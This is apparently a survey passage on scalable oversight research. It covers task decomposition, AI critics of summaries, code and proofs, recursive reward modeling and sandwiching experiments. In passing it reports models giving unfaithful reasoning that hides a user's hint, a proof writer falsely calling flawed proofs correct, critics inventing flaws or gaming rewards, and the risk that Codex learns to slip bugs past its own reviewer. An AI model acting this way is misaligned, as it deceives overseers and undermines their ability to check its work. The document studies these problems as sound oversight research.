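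Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, give the example of long-range forecasts, whose quality depends on the assumptions and evidence behind them. Feedback that ignores these favors forecasts that merely look good. The Ought team also thought the timing was right because language models were still too weak to do complex tasks in one go, which gave developers a practical reason to split the tasks up anyway. They expected training on final results to eventually perform better unless the tools for splitting tasks improved.

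In EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition*, GPT-3 evaluated nested arithmetic expressions either all at once or one step at a time. With one level of nesting, it got 15% right all at once and 66% in steps. With three levels, it got 1.6% and 17%. Splitting helped in each case, but deeper expressions have more steps, and a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

Reppert and colleagues worked with real scientific papers. In their method, a developer writes a program that splits a task into many calls to a language model, then compares its answers with known correct ones. The developer looks through the intermediate answers for the step that failed, splits or rewrites that step, and runs the program again. "Iterated" in the paper's title refers to these revisions by a person, not to retraining a model on its own amplified answers.

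One of their tasks was to determine whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. Elicit's existing method picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and had the model answer from it. In all 14 trials that this method got wrong, there was a placebo, and the method had missed the paragraph that said so most clearly. The revised program went about it in two ways, one based on the groups in the trial and one based on every paragraph in turn. Here is how it handled a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania:

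| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which describes the groups better, paragraph 7 or paragraph 12? | Paragraph 12 |
| What were the groups? | Azithromycin, placebo |
| What did each group receive? | The antibiotic; the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle |
| Does either group look like a placebo group? | Yes |
| Could participants tell which group they were in? | Yes |
| Judging by the groups, was there a placebo? | Unclear |
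| Was there a placebo, according to each paragraph? | Yes, unclear, … |
| Judging by the paragraphs, was there a placebo? | Yes |
| Both taken together, was there a placebo? | Yes |

The final answer is correct, but one subanswer is wrong. The bottles had identical labels, so participants could not have told the groups apart. Because of this mistake, the first method ended in "unclear", and the answer came entirely from the paragraphs. Anyone who reads the table can find the mistake, which is the kind of transparency Ought wanted. By reading such records, the team noticed that the same thing happened whenever the program examined the groups, and that nearly all the improvement came from going through the paragraphs.

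| Task | Elicit's existing method | Best revised program |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| What groups did the trial have? | 55% | 86% |
| Did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about papers on language processing | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, but the tests were small (only 20 trials for describing the placebo), and splitting does not account for all of the improvement. On the language-processing papers, a better way of picking paragraphs raised the score from 38% to 55%, and putting a few solved examples in the prompt accounted for the rest of the gain. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" answered the placebo question correctly 94% of the time, although it described the placebo correctly in only 10% of cases. Reppert and colleagues write that splitting mostly helped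 the model use a long text, which GPT-3 also had difficulty doing with books.

They also state that they always had the correct answer, which is how the developer knew which runs to investigate. Without it, the developer would have had to notice from the reasoning alone that people can't tell identical bottles apart.

### Subquestions in separate contexts

Splitting might also help with supervision by making a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Models often do better if they write out their reasoning before answering, a method called chain of thought. But the written reasoning isn't always the real reason for the answer. If a user hints at a wrong answer, a model may adopt it and then write an argument for it that never mentions the hint.

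*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared chain of thought with two kinds of splitting, using a model from Anthropic's Claude family. For example, to answer whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model asks when The Shins formed (1996) and when Paramore formed (2004), and concludes yes. In one kind of splitting, factored decomposition, each subquestion goes to the model in a fresh context, without the original question. If a user has added "I think the answer is no" to the original question, that remark is absent from the context in which the model answers when Paramore formed. In the other kind, the model writes all the subquestions and subanswers in one continuous text, with the remark still in its context.

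The researchers tested the methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. To measure faithfulness, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and checked whether its final answer changed, as it should if the answer depended on the reasoning. They also had a user suggest a wrong answer and measured how much accuracy dropped.

| | Chain of thought | Splitting in one context | Splitting in separate contexts |
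|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning on both measures but lowered accuracy by about four points. When the model split the question but wrote everything in one context, it followed the wrong suggestion more often than with ordinary chain of thought, so isolating the subquestions matters. Amplification also isolates them, since each copy of X sees only its own subquestion. But isolation also causes failures like those in Ought's film reviews. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that was unanswerable without the missing context, got no useful answer, and asked the same thing again.

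A drop of 9.2 points remained, probably because the suggestion appears again in the last step, when the model combines the subanswers. That step is difficult even without the suggestion. Reppert and colleagues cite a study by Ofir Press and others in which models got about 40% of the main questions wrong even when they had answered every subquestion correctly.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that research on splitting problems was heading for a dead end, though he described his argument as intentionally one-sided and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. He compared the tree of people consulting people to an infinite bureaucracy. Real bureaucracies work badly even though most of the people in them want to help, he said, because it is hard to coordinate work and to define where one person's job ends and another's begins. He saw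 Ought's relay experiment as another example. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that one person would often end up ignoring them and solving the whole problem alone.

Wentworth accepts that people can split some problems, as factories do every day. But he argues that a strategy for making AI safe would have to split every problem it met, and a single problem that couldn't be split could ruin the result. An engineer who agreed with him explained why design work is hard to split. The best solution to a problem with a device's laser may be to change its algorithm, and the best solution to a problem with its chip may be to notice that the customer needs something else. Ten people can design such a device if they keep explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

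He also expects errors to spread through persuasion. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores the assigned subquestion and sends back an urgent message for the person at the top. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is true. A very large tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive ones will reach the top.

Other researchers replied that a tree of model copies differs from a company in important ways. In much of economic theory, organizations are inefficient because their members have conflicting interests, and copies of one model that is only trying to do the task would have no careers to protect. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Prices are useful even among people who trust each other, because people can use them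 to see what something costs someone else. A member of one shared house reported that during the pandemic the residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk, and that most of this ended once each resident paid the house for the risk they took.

There was also disagreement about whether scale would help. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, far more than any organization has employed. Perhaps such a tree could use methods that no company can. Wentworth saw no reason to expect this, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

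He did accept one reply. A company has to teach its working methods to each new employee, but if one model fills every position, developers have to teach it only once, so they can use a much more elaborate method. He added that if proposals depend on this advantage, researchers should be testing it.

The relay experiment can't settle the dispute because its players had little practice, the average problem received only about an hour of work, and the players worked one after another. The point about shared working methods is easier to test, and later systems in which a model delegates to copies of itself provide such a test.

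### Models that learn to delegate

In the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, a model writes code that cuts up a long text and calls a language model on the pieces. Each call can split its piece further. On a 32,000-token task that requires comparing pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored 44 with code but no calls, 58 with one level of calls, 65.5 with two and 76 with three. Extra levels helped less on the other tests, and on questions about large collections of code the third level lowered the score from 66 to 58. Still, the pair-comparison task showed a benefit from depth that Ought had not been able to show with people.

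Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to split questions. First, a model 60 times larger split the questions and Qwen3-8B answered the subquestions. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 selected records of these runs, and its scores on the four tests rose by a median of 28.3%, even though the training tasks came from domains unrelated to the tests.

This is distillation, but the model learns a different skill than in 2018. In the reshuffling task, X learned to answer without subquestions. Qwen3-8B learned from a stronger model to ask the subquestions, which had been the job of the person H. This kind of imitation may not need an answer key, but it needs a model that can already do the task well, and amplification is meant for tasks where no such model exists yet.

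In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on short versions of benchmark tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. When the model could delegate, its scores on the long versions closely followed its training scores. When it had to take in the whole text at once, it often scored higher in training, but the improvement did not carry over to the long versions. They suggest this is because a longer task only means more calls, and each call still gets a short, familiar piece.

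Training on one subject also helped with another if questions in both could be split the same way. For harder tasks, RLM-27B was trained on easier synthetic imitations with fake tools and fake replies from the sub-calls. It improved on its starting model by an average of 26.9% on a set of difficult benchmarks while using about half as many tokens. The reinforcement learning on benchmarks requires tasks with known answers and doesn't use human judgments of the subanswers.

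Known answers are harder to get for the subtasks, because the agent invents the subtasks as it works. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, had the agent judge the results itself. Before it hands a subtask to a copy, the agent writes a few criteria for success and gives each a weight. Another run of the same model later scores the copy's work on each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the copy's reward. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and scores of 1 and 0.5, the reward is 0.85. If the copy didn't complete the subtask, the reward is zero.

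An agent could easily learn to write criteria that are worthless but easy to meet. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues had several copies of the agent attempt the same subtask and used a program or an outside language model to check which succeeded. The agent earned a reward for criteria that ranked the successes above the failures. It also earned a reward for splitting tasks well. If the whole task succeeded, each delegation received credit equal to the share of the smallest subtasks in its branch, so delegating to a copy whose branch contained three of the four smallest subtasks earned 0.75. If the whole task failed, no delegation received credit.

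They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two text-based environments, a crafting game in which complicated items require simpler ones and a shared world in which agents have to coordinate:

| Method | Crafting game | Shared world |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no further training | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Delegation allowed, no further training | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| One agent, trained (better of two methods) | 33.1% | 39.3% |
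| Delegation, with an outside check on every subtask | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Delegation, with the agent's own criteria, which it never learned to improve | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Delegation, with criteria trained on checked outcomes | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, with a reward for good splitting | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Allowing the model to delegate added only three or four points until it had learned how to do so. This supports the reply that Wentworth accepted, since the model could learn a shared method of working and performed better once it had. It does not answer his main objection, which was about problems whose parts depend on one another in ways that nobody has written down, whereas a crafting recipe already lists the parts of the job.

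The rows about criteria matter more for supervision. In the shared world, where subtasks have no program to check them, the agent's own criteria gave no improvement over outside checks until the agent had trained them on checked outcomes. When Lyu and colleagues added a reward that needed no checking and favored criteria that spread the scores apart, success in the crafting game fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. The model could judge its own subtasks usefully only after learning from an outside source which attempts had worked, and even then the reward for the whole task came from the environment.

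The reinforcement-learning systems therefore test whether splitting questions extends what a model can do, but not whether it lets people supervise work they can't check, because those people would have no verified outcomes to train the model on.

### The full loop

No published experiment appears to have put a language model through repeated rounds of amplification and distillation with human judgment as the only standard. In such an experiment, researchers could use an answer key to score the result, but not to decide what the model learns from.

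The 2018 experiments ran the whole loop, but on strings of symbols and with a program in place of the person. The book project relied on people's judgments and had no answer key, but left out distillation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues mention work by Snell and others (2022) that split questions to reach answers, then distilled those answers back into the original model, which covers one turn of the loop. In another method, STaR, a model trains on its own written reasoning, but an answer key is used to select only the reasoning that led to correct answers.

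Self-evaluating agents are close to amplification in structure, since one model splits tasks, solves them and judges the results, and improves at all three. They lack the human standard, though. Lyu and colleagues leave to future work tasks whose final outcome cannot be verified exactly, which are the kind amplification was designed for.

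## Models that point out flaws for human evaluators

Recursive reward modeling does not specify what kind of help evaluators should get. Researchers at OpenAI chose to train language models to write critiques, each of which describes a flaw in an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues began with critiques of short summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022).

Critiques were chosen to expose flaws that people tend to overlook. A plot summary, like the one in the fantasy-novel example, is little use to an evaluator who doesn't know where to look, but a critique points out the flaw. Critiques also suit the 2018 formula with two quantifiers, because the evaluator only has to judge whether a critique is right.

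### One model that answers and criticizes

Saunders and colleagues built several linked tasks around a main one, which was to summarize one aspect of a short text. In one example, the task is to identify the setting of a story whose narrator describes a quiet, hard-working king and finally calls him "Minecraft Steve", after the video game.

| Task | What the model receives | Output in this example |
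|---|---|---|
| Answer | Story and question | A medieval kingdom |
| Detect flaws | The same, plus the answer | Yes, the answer has a flaw |
| Criticize | The same | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge the critique | The same, plus the critique | Yes, the critique is helpful |
| Refine | The same | A medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft |

Labelers demonstrated each task, and the team used supervised learning to train the models to imitate these demonstrations. The team collected them in rounds because labelers needed model-written answers to criticize and then model-written critiques to judge.

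A single network learned all the tasks together, so any knowledge it could use in answering was also available when it wrote critiques. An earlier, weaker model might have missed subtle flaws. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their critiques of their own summaries improved even faster. People still wrote more helpful critiques than the best model did.

To test the critiques, the team asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labelers worked alone, and others also saw eight critiques from the best model. The summaries came from that model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to notice. Labelers who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws overall.

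| | Without help | With eight critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries in which labelers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The planted flaws make this result more convincing, because the person who planted a flaw knows whether a labeler found it. A longer list of flaws alone could mean that labelers accepted whatever the model suggested. The person who planted the flaws also judged which of the other critiques were valid, and the share that were valid hardly changed when labelers had assistance.

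Most of the additional flaws were minor, however, and people don't need help with this task. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) says that people can evaluate such a summary in about 10 minutes. Saunders and colleagues had first tried using critiques to help people choose the better of two answers, as RLHF usually requires. Critiques written by people made labelers more accurate, but the benefit from model-written ones was too small to distinguish from noise, so the team switched to listing flaws.

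They also did not train a summarizer on the assisted judgments. They name this as a next step, followed by training critics of critics, so their experiment tests whether a model can help human evaluators but not the rest of the recursion.

### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

Critiques can only protect an evaluator from flaws that the critic states. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well the same model generates answers, discriminates good answers from bad ones, and writes critiques that a person can use to tell them apart. They call the differences between these abilities generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

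To compare the three abilities on one scale, they used each one to select the model's answers and measured how good the selected answers were. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a model writes two summaries for each question.

- **Generator:** Picking one of the two at random gives an average rating of 4.0.
- **Discriminator:** The model estimates how likely each summary is to have a flaw. Keeping the one with the lower estimate gives an average of 4.6.
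- **Critique:** The model writes a critique of each summary, and a person checks whether it is valid and how serious the flaw is. Keeping the summary with the less serious valid critique gives an average of 4.3.

The discriminator improves the result by 0.6, and the critiques improve it by 0.3. The 0.3 difference is the gap between discrimination and critique. It could arise when the model rates a summary as likely to be flawed because the summary names the wrong murderer, but then writes a critique about a spelling mistake.

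In the real summarization experiment, models were better at telling good summaries from bad ones than at critiquing them, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. This is a problem for training, because a model rewarded for answers that survive criticism could learn to produce the flaws that its critic leaves out.

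The comparison is imperfect because a discriminator might recognize a careless labeler's writing style without detecting any particular flaw that a critique could describe, while the person who checks each critique helps raise the critique score. The discriminator did better than critiques on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text.

Saunders and colleagues also simulated a simple two-step debate, in which an answer counts as good unless its critique holds up. They used the model's estimate of whether a critique was helpful in place of a human judge. Even with the best of many critiques, this method was worse at telling honest summaries from misleading ones than asking the model directly whether a summary had a flaw. One possible reason is that a critique can be rated helpful even if the flaw it points out is minor. For one summary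 of a text about human rights, the model wrote five critiques, all about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals", and labelers marked three of them as helpful.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to critique computer code rather than summaries, using reinforcement learning rather than imitation. Their critic, CriticGPT, is a version of GPT-4 that quotes lines from a program and comments on what is wrong with them. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only from the directory "/safedir". Its function checked whether a file's location began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a directory named "/safedir2" would also pass the check.

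To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, complained about trivial matters or invented a problem. The team used the contractors' overall rankings to train the critic with RLHF.

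Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human reviews more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. By a rough extrapolation, a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to detect inserted bugs as well as CriticGPT did.

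In another condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These joint reviews beat unassisted human reviews 60% of the time, about as often as CriticGPT did alone. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's own reviews but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Unassisted reviewers invented the fewest bugs. In the joint reviews, people therefore helped mostly by removing false claims.

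A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search that generates 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each quoted passage. Suppose a critique that quotes two passages scores 2.0 and one that quotes four scores 1.4. A bonus of 0.1 per passage would give totals of 2.2 and 1.8, so the search would pick the first critique. A bonus of 0.5 would give 3.0 and 3.4, so it would pick the second. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance would produce the best training data. Finding out would require collecting data and training a model separately for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

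They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second labelers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Because the critic had picked out the answers in the first group, the difference partly reflects its ability to direct people's attention to suspicious answers, and doesn't measure how much a critique improves someone's judgment of a given answer.

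The more direct test of whether critiques help people judge correctness used difficult programming-contest problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct without running either, and automatic tests determined which was correct. Critiques did not help the contractors significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to find a correct program, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug in the incorrect one. The critic was also an early version without the search.

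Results from CriticGPT complicate the earlier finding about unexpressed knowledge. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to predict whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. A critic can evidently describe flaws that a discriminator misses, so the discriminator's performance is not an upper limit on what a model can detect.

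McAleese and colleagues call critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modeling. They trained the critic but did not use the assisted judgments to train a better code-writing model, and they note that consistent errors by the critic could make such training worse. OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to bring similar critics into its labelers' work.

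### Code review in daily use

By late 2025, OpenAI was using a critic to review every proposed code change in its own projects. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users. CriticGPT saw only a short program, but the newer reviewer can search the whole code base and run code, which lets it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

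Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that developers would trust the comments it does make. They treat a comment as worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking it and the expected cost of a false alarm:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 20. (These numbers are invented.) A comment with a 70% chance of being correct saves an average of 42 − 10 − 6 = 26 minutes. At a 20% chance, the average is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out.

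When automated checks supply the reward for training a model that writes code, Trębacz and colleagues would rather catch as many errors as possible, even with more false alarms than they would accept in the reviewer that developers use. They therefore keep the two separate. This also means that human judgments made with the deployed reviewer's help are not used to train the next code-writing model. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz (2025) described developers' reactions as a possible source of training signals for recursive reward modeling.

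Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, share the same underlying model, so Codex could learn to write code that gets past its own review. To watch for this, Trębacz and colleagues compare how often comments lead to a change, which was 46% of the time for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. They consider these rates similar enough to suggest that review still works. But the rates cover only what the reviewer comments on, so a bug that Codex had learned to hide would not appear in either.

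### Whether critiques are easier to judge

All of this assumes that an evaluator can judge a critique more easily than the answer itself. That was not obviously true for the summaries, since labelers agreed with each other about 75% of the time when comparing critiques and about as often when comparing answers.

Critiques of code were similarly hard to judge. On ordinary answers from ChatGPT, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed much more when they had a description of an inserted bug, because they could check whether a critique mentioned it. Critics trained without inserted bugs were much worse, probably because the ratings were less consistent. Such descriptions would not be available for flaws that no person knows about. In her talk, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.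 She had several times dismissed a comment on her own code and then discovered, after an hour's work, that the reviewer was right.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, directly tested the assumption that a critique is easier to judge than an answer. They also extended it to further levels, reasoning that a critique of critiques might be easier still. They had 32 college graduates answer multiple-choice questions. At the first level, a person read two other people's answers, explained which reasoning was right and gave a final answer. At the second, another person also read two such critiques before giving a final answer.

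Accuracy rose at each level, but people at higher levels could draw on more of other people's work. A fair comparison is a majority vote among people at a lower level that takes about the same total effort.

| Test | One answer | One critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
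| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Each test had 64 questions, so one question was worth about 1.6 percentage points. The critique of critiques beat the best vote by more than one question only in mathematics. It did save time on some tests, such as Chinese reading, where the final person needed about 10 minutes, compared with 18 for answering alone.

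The experiment also doesn't fully separate judging a critique from judging an answer, because people at every level answered the original question and could see all the earlier work. Someone might ignore the critiques and pick the better of the two original answers.

Wen and colleagues then had people evaluate AI models' answers and critiques on tests where the models did better than the people, which is closer to what recursive reward modeling needs. On difficult mathematics questions, people working alone were right 44% of the time, and the larger of two models, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 63% of the time. People who read two of the model's answers reached 69%, and those who also read its critiques reached 70%. With another level of critiques, accuracy fell to 66%. This extra level lowered accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and test, so adding levels does not reliably make evaluation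 easier.

Models mostly failed to improve their own accuracy through repeated critiques. On a set of harder questions, when one of two answers was correct, critiques from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached the correct answer 56% of the time, compared with 42% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Both are small models from 2024 without special training as critics.

### Critics as a source of reward

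In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained critics of mathematical proofs and used them to train a model that writes proofs. This comes much closer to the full recursion than the OpenAI experiments do. Mathematicians first scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally wrong). A critic, or "verifier", then learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

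Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof 0.5 earns the full reward even if it invented the flaw it describes. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's critiques too, and trained a second critic to judge whether the flaws were real and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the second critic's rating, so a correct score with an invented flaw could earn nothing. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the second critic supplied both these ratings and the reward, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write critiques that this critic rates highly.

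Shao and colleagues then used the verifier's scores to reward the proof writer. When asked to write a proof and check it in one go, the writer tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find mistakes. So they based 76% of the writer's reward on the proof and 24% on an honest assessment of it. A worthless proof earns 0 if the writer calls it perfect and 0.24 if the writer accurately describes its flaws. This directly rewards a model for describing the flaws it can detect, which Saunders and colleagues had found their models often didn't do.

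As the writer improved, it produced proofs with subtler mistakes, and the verifier needed new training examples. Mathematicians labeled these proofs with the help of several critiques from the verifier. These assisted judgments trained a better verifier, which then trained a better writer, as in recursive reward modeling. In the last two rounds, an automated process replaced the mathematicians. The verifier examined each proof many times, the second level of criticism checked the reported flaws, and the proof received a low score only if enough critiques survived. In checks, these scores agreed well with expert judgments.

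Using a large amount of computation per problem, the final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues found that checking a reported flaw was easier than finding one, for both people and models. This makes sense for proofs, since a critique can point to a particular step that doesn't follow. The finding is weaker evidence that checking is easier in tasks like long-range forecasting, where a critic may point to a doubtful assumption that nobody can show to be right or wrong.

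Outside mathematics, the main difficulty is getting enough reliable judgments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also trains reward models to give correct critiques as well as correct verdicts, using human-written critiques, and reports that good critiques are difficult and expensive to collect. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to get more use out of each critique. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, using a reward model of similar strength. In place of a human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 gave detailed feedback and a score for a limited number of stories.

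The reward model was easy to exploit when it wasn't trained on the expert's feedback, and the story writer achieved only 8% of the improvement possible from training directly on the expert's scores. When the reward model learned from the expert's full written feedback, with new feedback collected during training, the story writer achieved about 80% of that improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments. A reward model that learned only from the expert's scores became unreliable sooner than one that learned from the written feedback, so the written reasons evidently help a reward model learn what the expert values. But the expert was much more capable than the model being trained, so the experiment addresses a shortage of expert time, whereas recursive reward modeling is also meant for work that experts cannot judge.

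In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use a critic that is weaker than the model it criticizes. The critic only has to suggest a revision that helps the stronger model use its own knowledge, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. They select the better critiques and train the stronger model to produce the resulting improved answers without help. Its performance rises during training. This resembles the distillation step in iterated amplification, with a weak model in the role of the person.

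A critic can also learn from whether its advice works. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) rewards a critic when the model it advises completes the task. A critic based on Qwen3-4B raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 25 percentage points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several pieces of information. The critic also helped larger models it had not trained with. But on tasks that a model can solve in one pass, the critic could learn to earn the reward by writing out the whole solution for the other model to copy. An evaluator who received such a critique would have another full answer to judge.

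## Sandwiching as a test of oversight before AI surpasses experts

The experiments on books, code and clinical trials all relied on someone who knew more than the evaluator, such as the contractors who planted the bugs. The 2018 proposals are meant for tasks where no such person exists. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this makes oversight methods hard to verify, because the tasks that require them are by definition hard for people to evaluate. If a system trained with such a method appears to misbehave, its overseers may not know whether it made a mistake or noticed something they missed.

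Researchers can test oversight before AI surpasses experts by choosing a task on which the model knows more than the overseers but less than the experts. The overseers then face the same difficulty that everyone may face later, and the experts can judge whether they overcame it.

### Cotra's proposal

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed this kind of experiment and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Cotra's main example was using GPT-3 for health advice. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about illness than most people have read, but by default it continued a prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted to know how people who understood less about illness than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had gotten it.

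In one project Cotra suggested, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions, using their own demonstrations and feedback. People who can't program then try to get equally good functions from the model by some other process. The engineers' version shows what the model can do when its trainers understand the work. She also suggested similar projects on long answers about economics or physics, and on translation by people who know only one of the two languages and have a dictionary.

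The non-experts may use any help except from the experts. When a commenter insisted that no data from the experts should enter the training, Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized this more. Models could help by explaining technical terms or summarizing papers, much like the helpers in recursive reward modeling. Many people could each work on a piece of the problem, as in amplification. Models could also explain their own behavior in simpler terms, which Cotra thought might count as a form of debate.

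Cotra ruled out games such as Go as test tasks. Models are superhuman at these games, but they can be trained on the score, so nobody has to judge a move they don't understand.

### The experiment with exam questions and short stories

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep trying to make the model do the task well until they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts then check the result. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method, run the inner loop again, and finally decide whether any method of that type is good enough. The aim is a method reliable enough that people could run the inner loop once and succeed without experts to correct them.

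Their own experiment simplified this design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts.

The four-option multiple-choice questions came from two sets. MMLU contains high-school, undergraduate and professional exam questions, many of which require specialized knowledge. QuALITY contains questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

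The data-labeling company Surge AI recruited five people for each set. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. It often made mistakes. Participants could question it however they liked and could reset the conversation to get a new answer without its earlier replies in view. They could not search the web. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, stating their confidence in each answer.

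| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, votes weighted by confidence | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, using the best of 20 written lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted votes | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

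People using the assistant beat the model's best result alone by about ten points on both MMLU and QuALITY. They also beat people working alone by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The people and the model evidently had different knowledge, and conversation was enough to combine some of it.

Participants found their own ways to handle an unreliable assistant. On MMLU, they came to trust it on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and facts before showing it the whole question, so that a confident wrong answer wouldn't sway them. Others asked whether each of the four options was true or false, resetting the conversation between options, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

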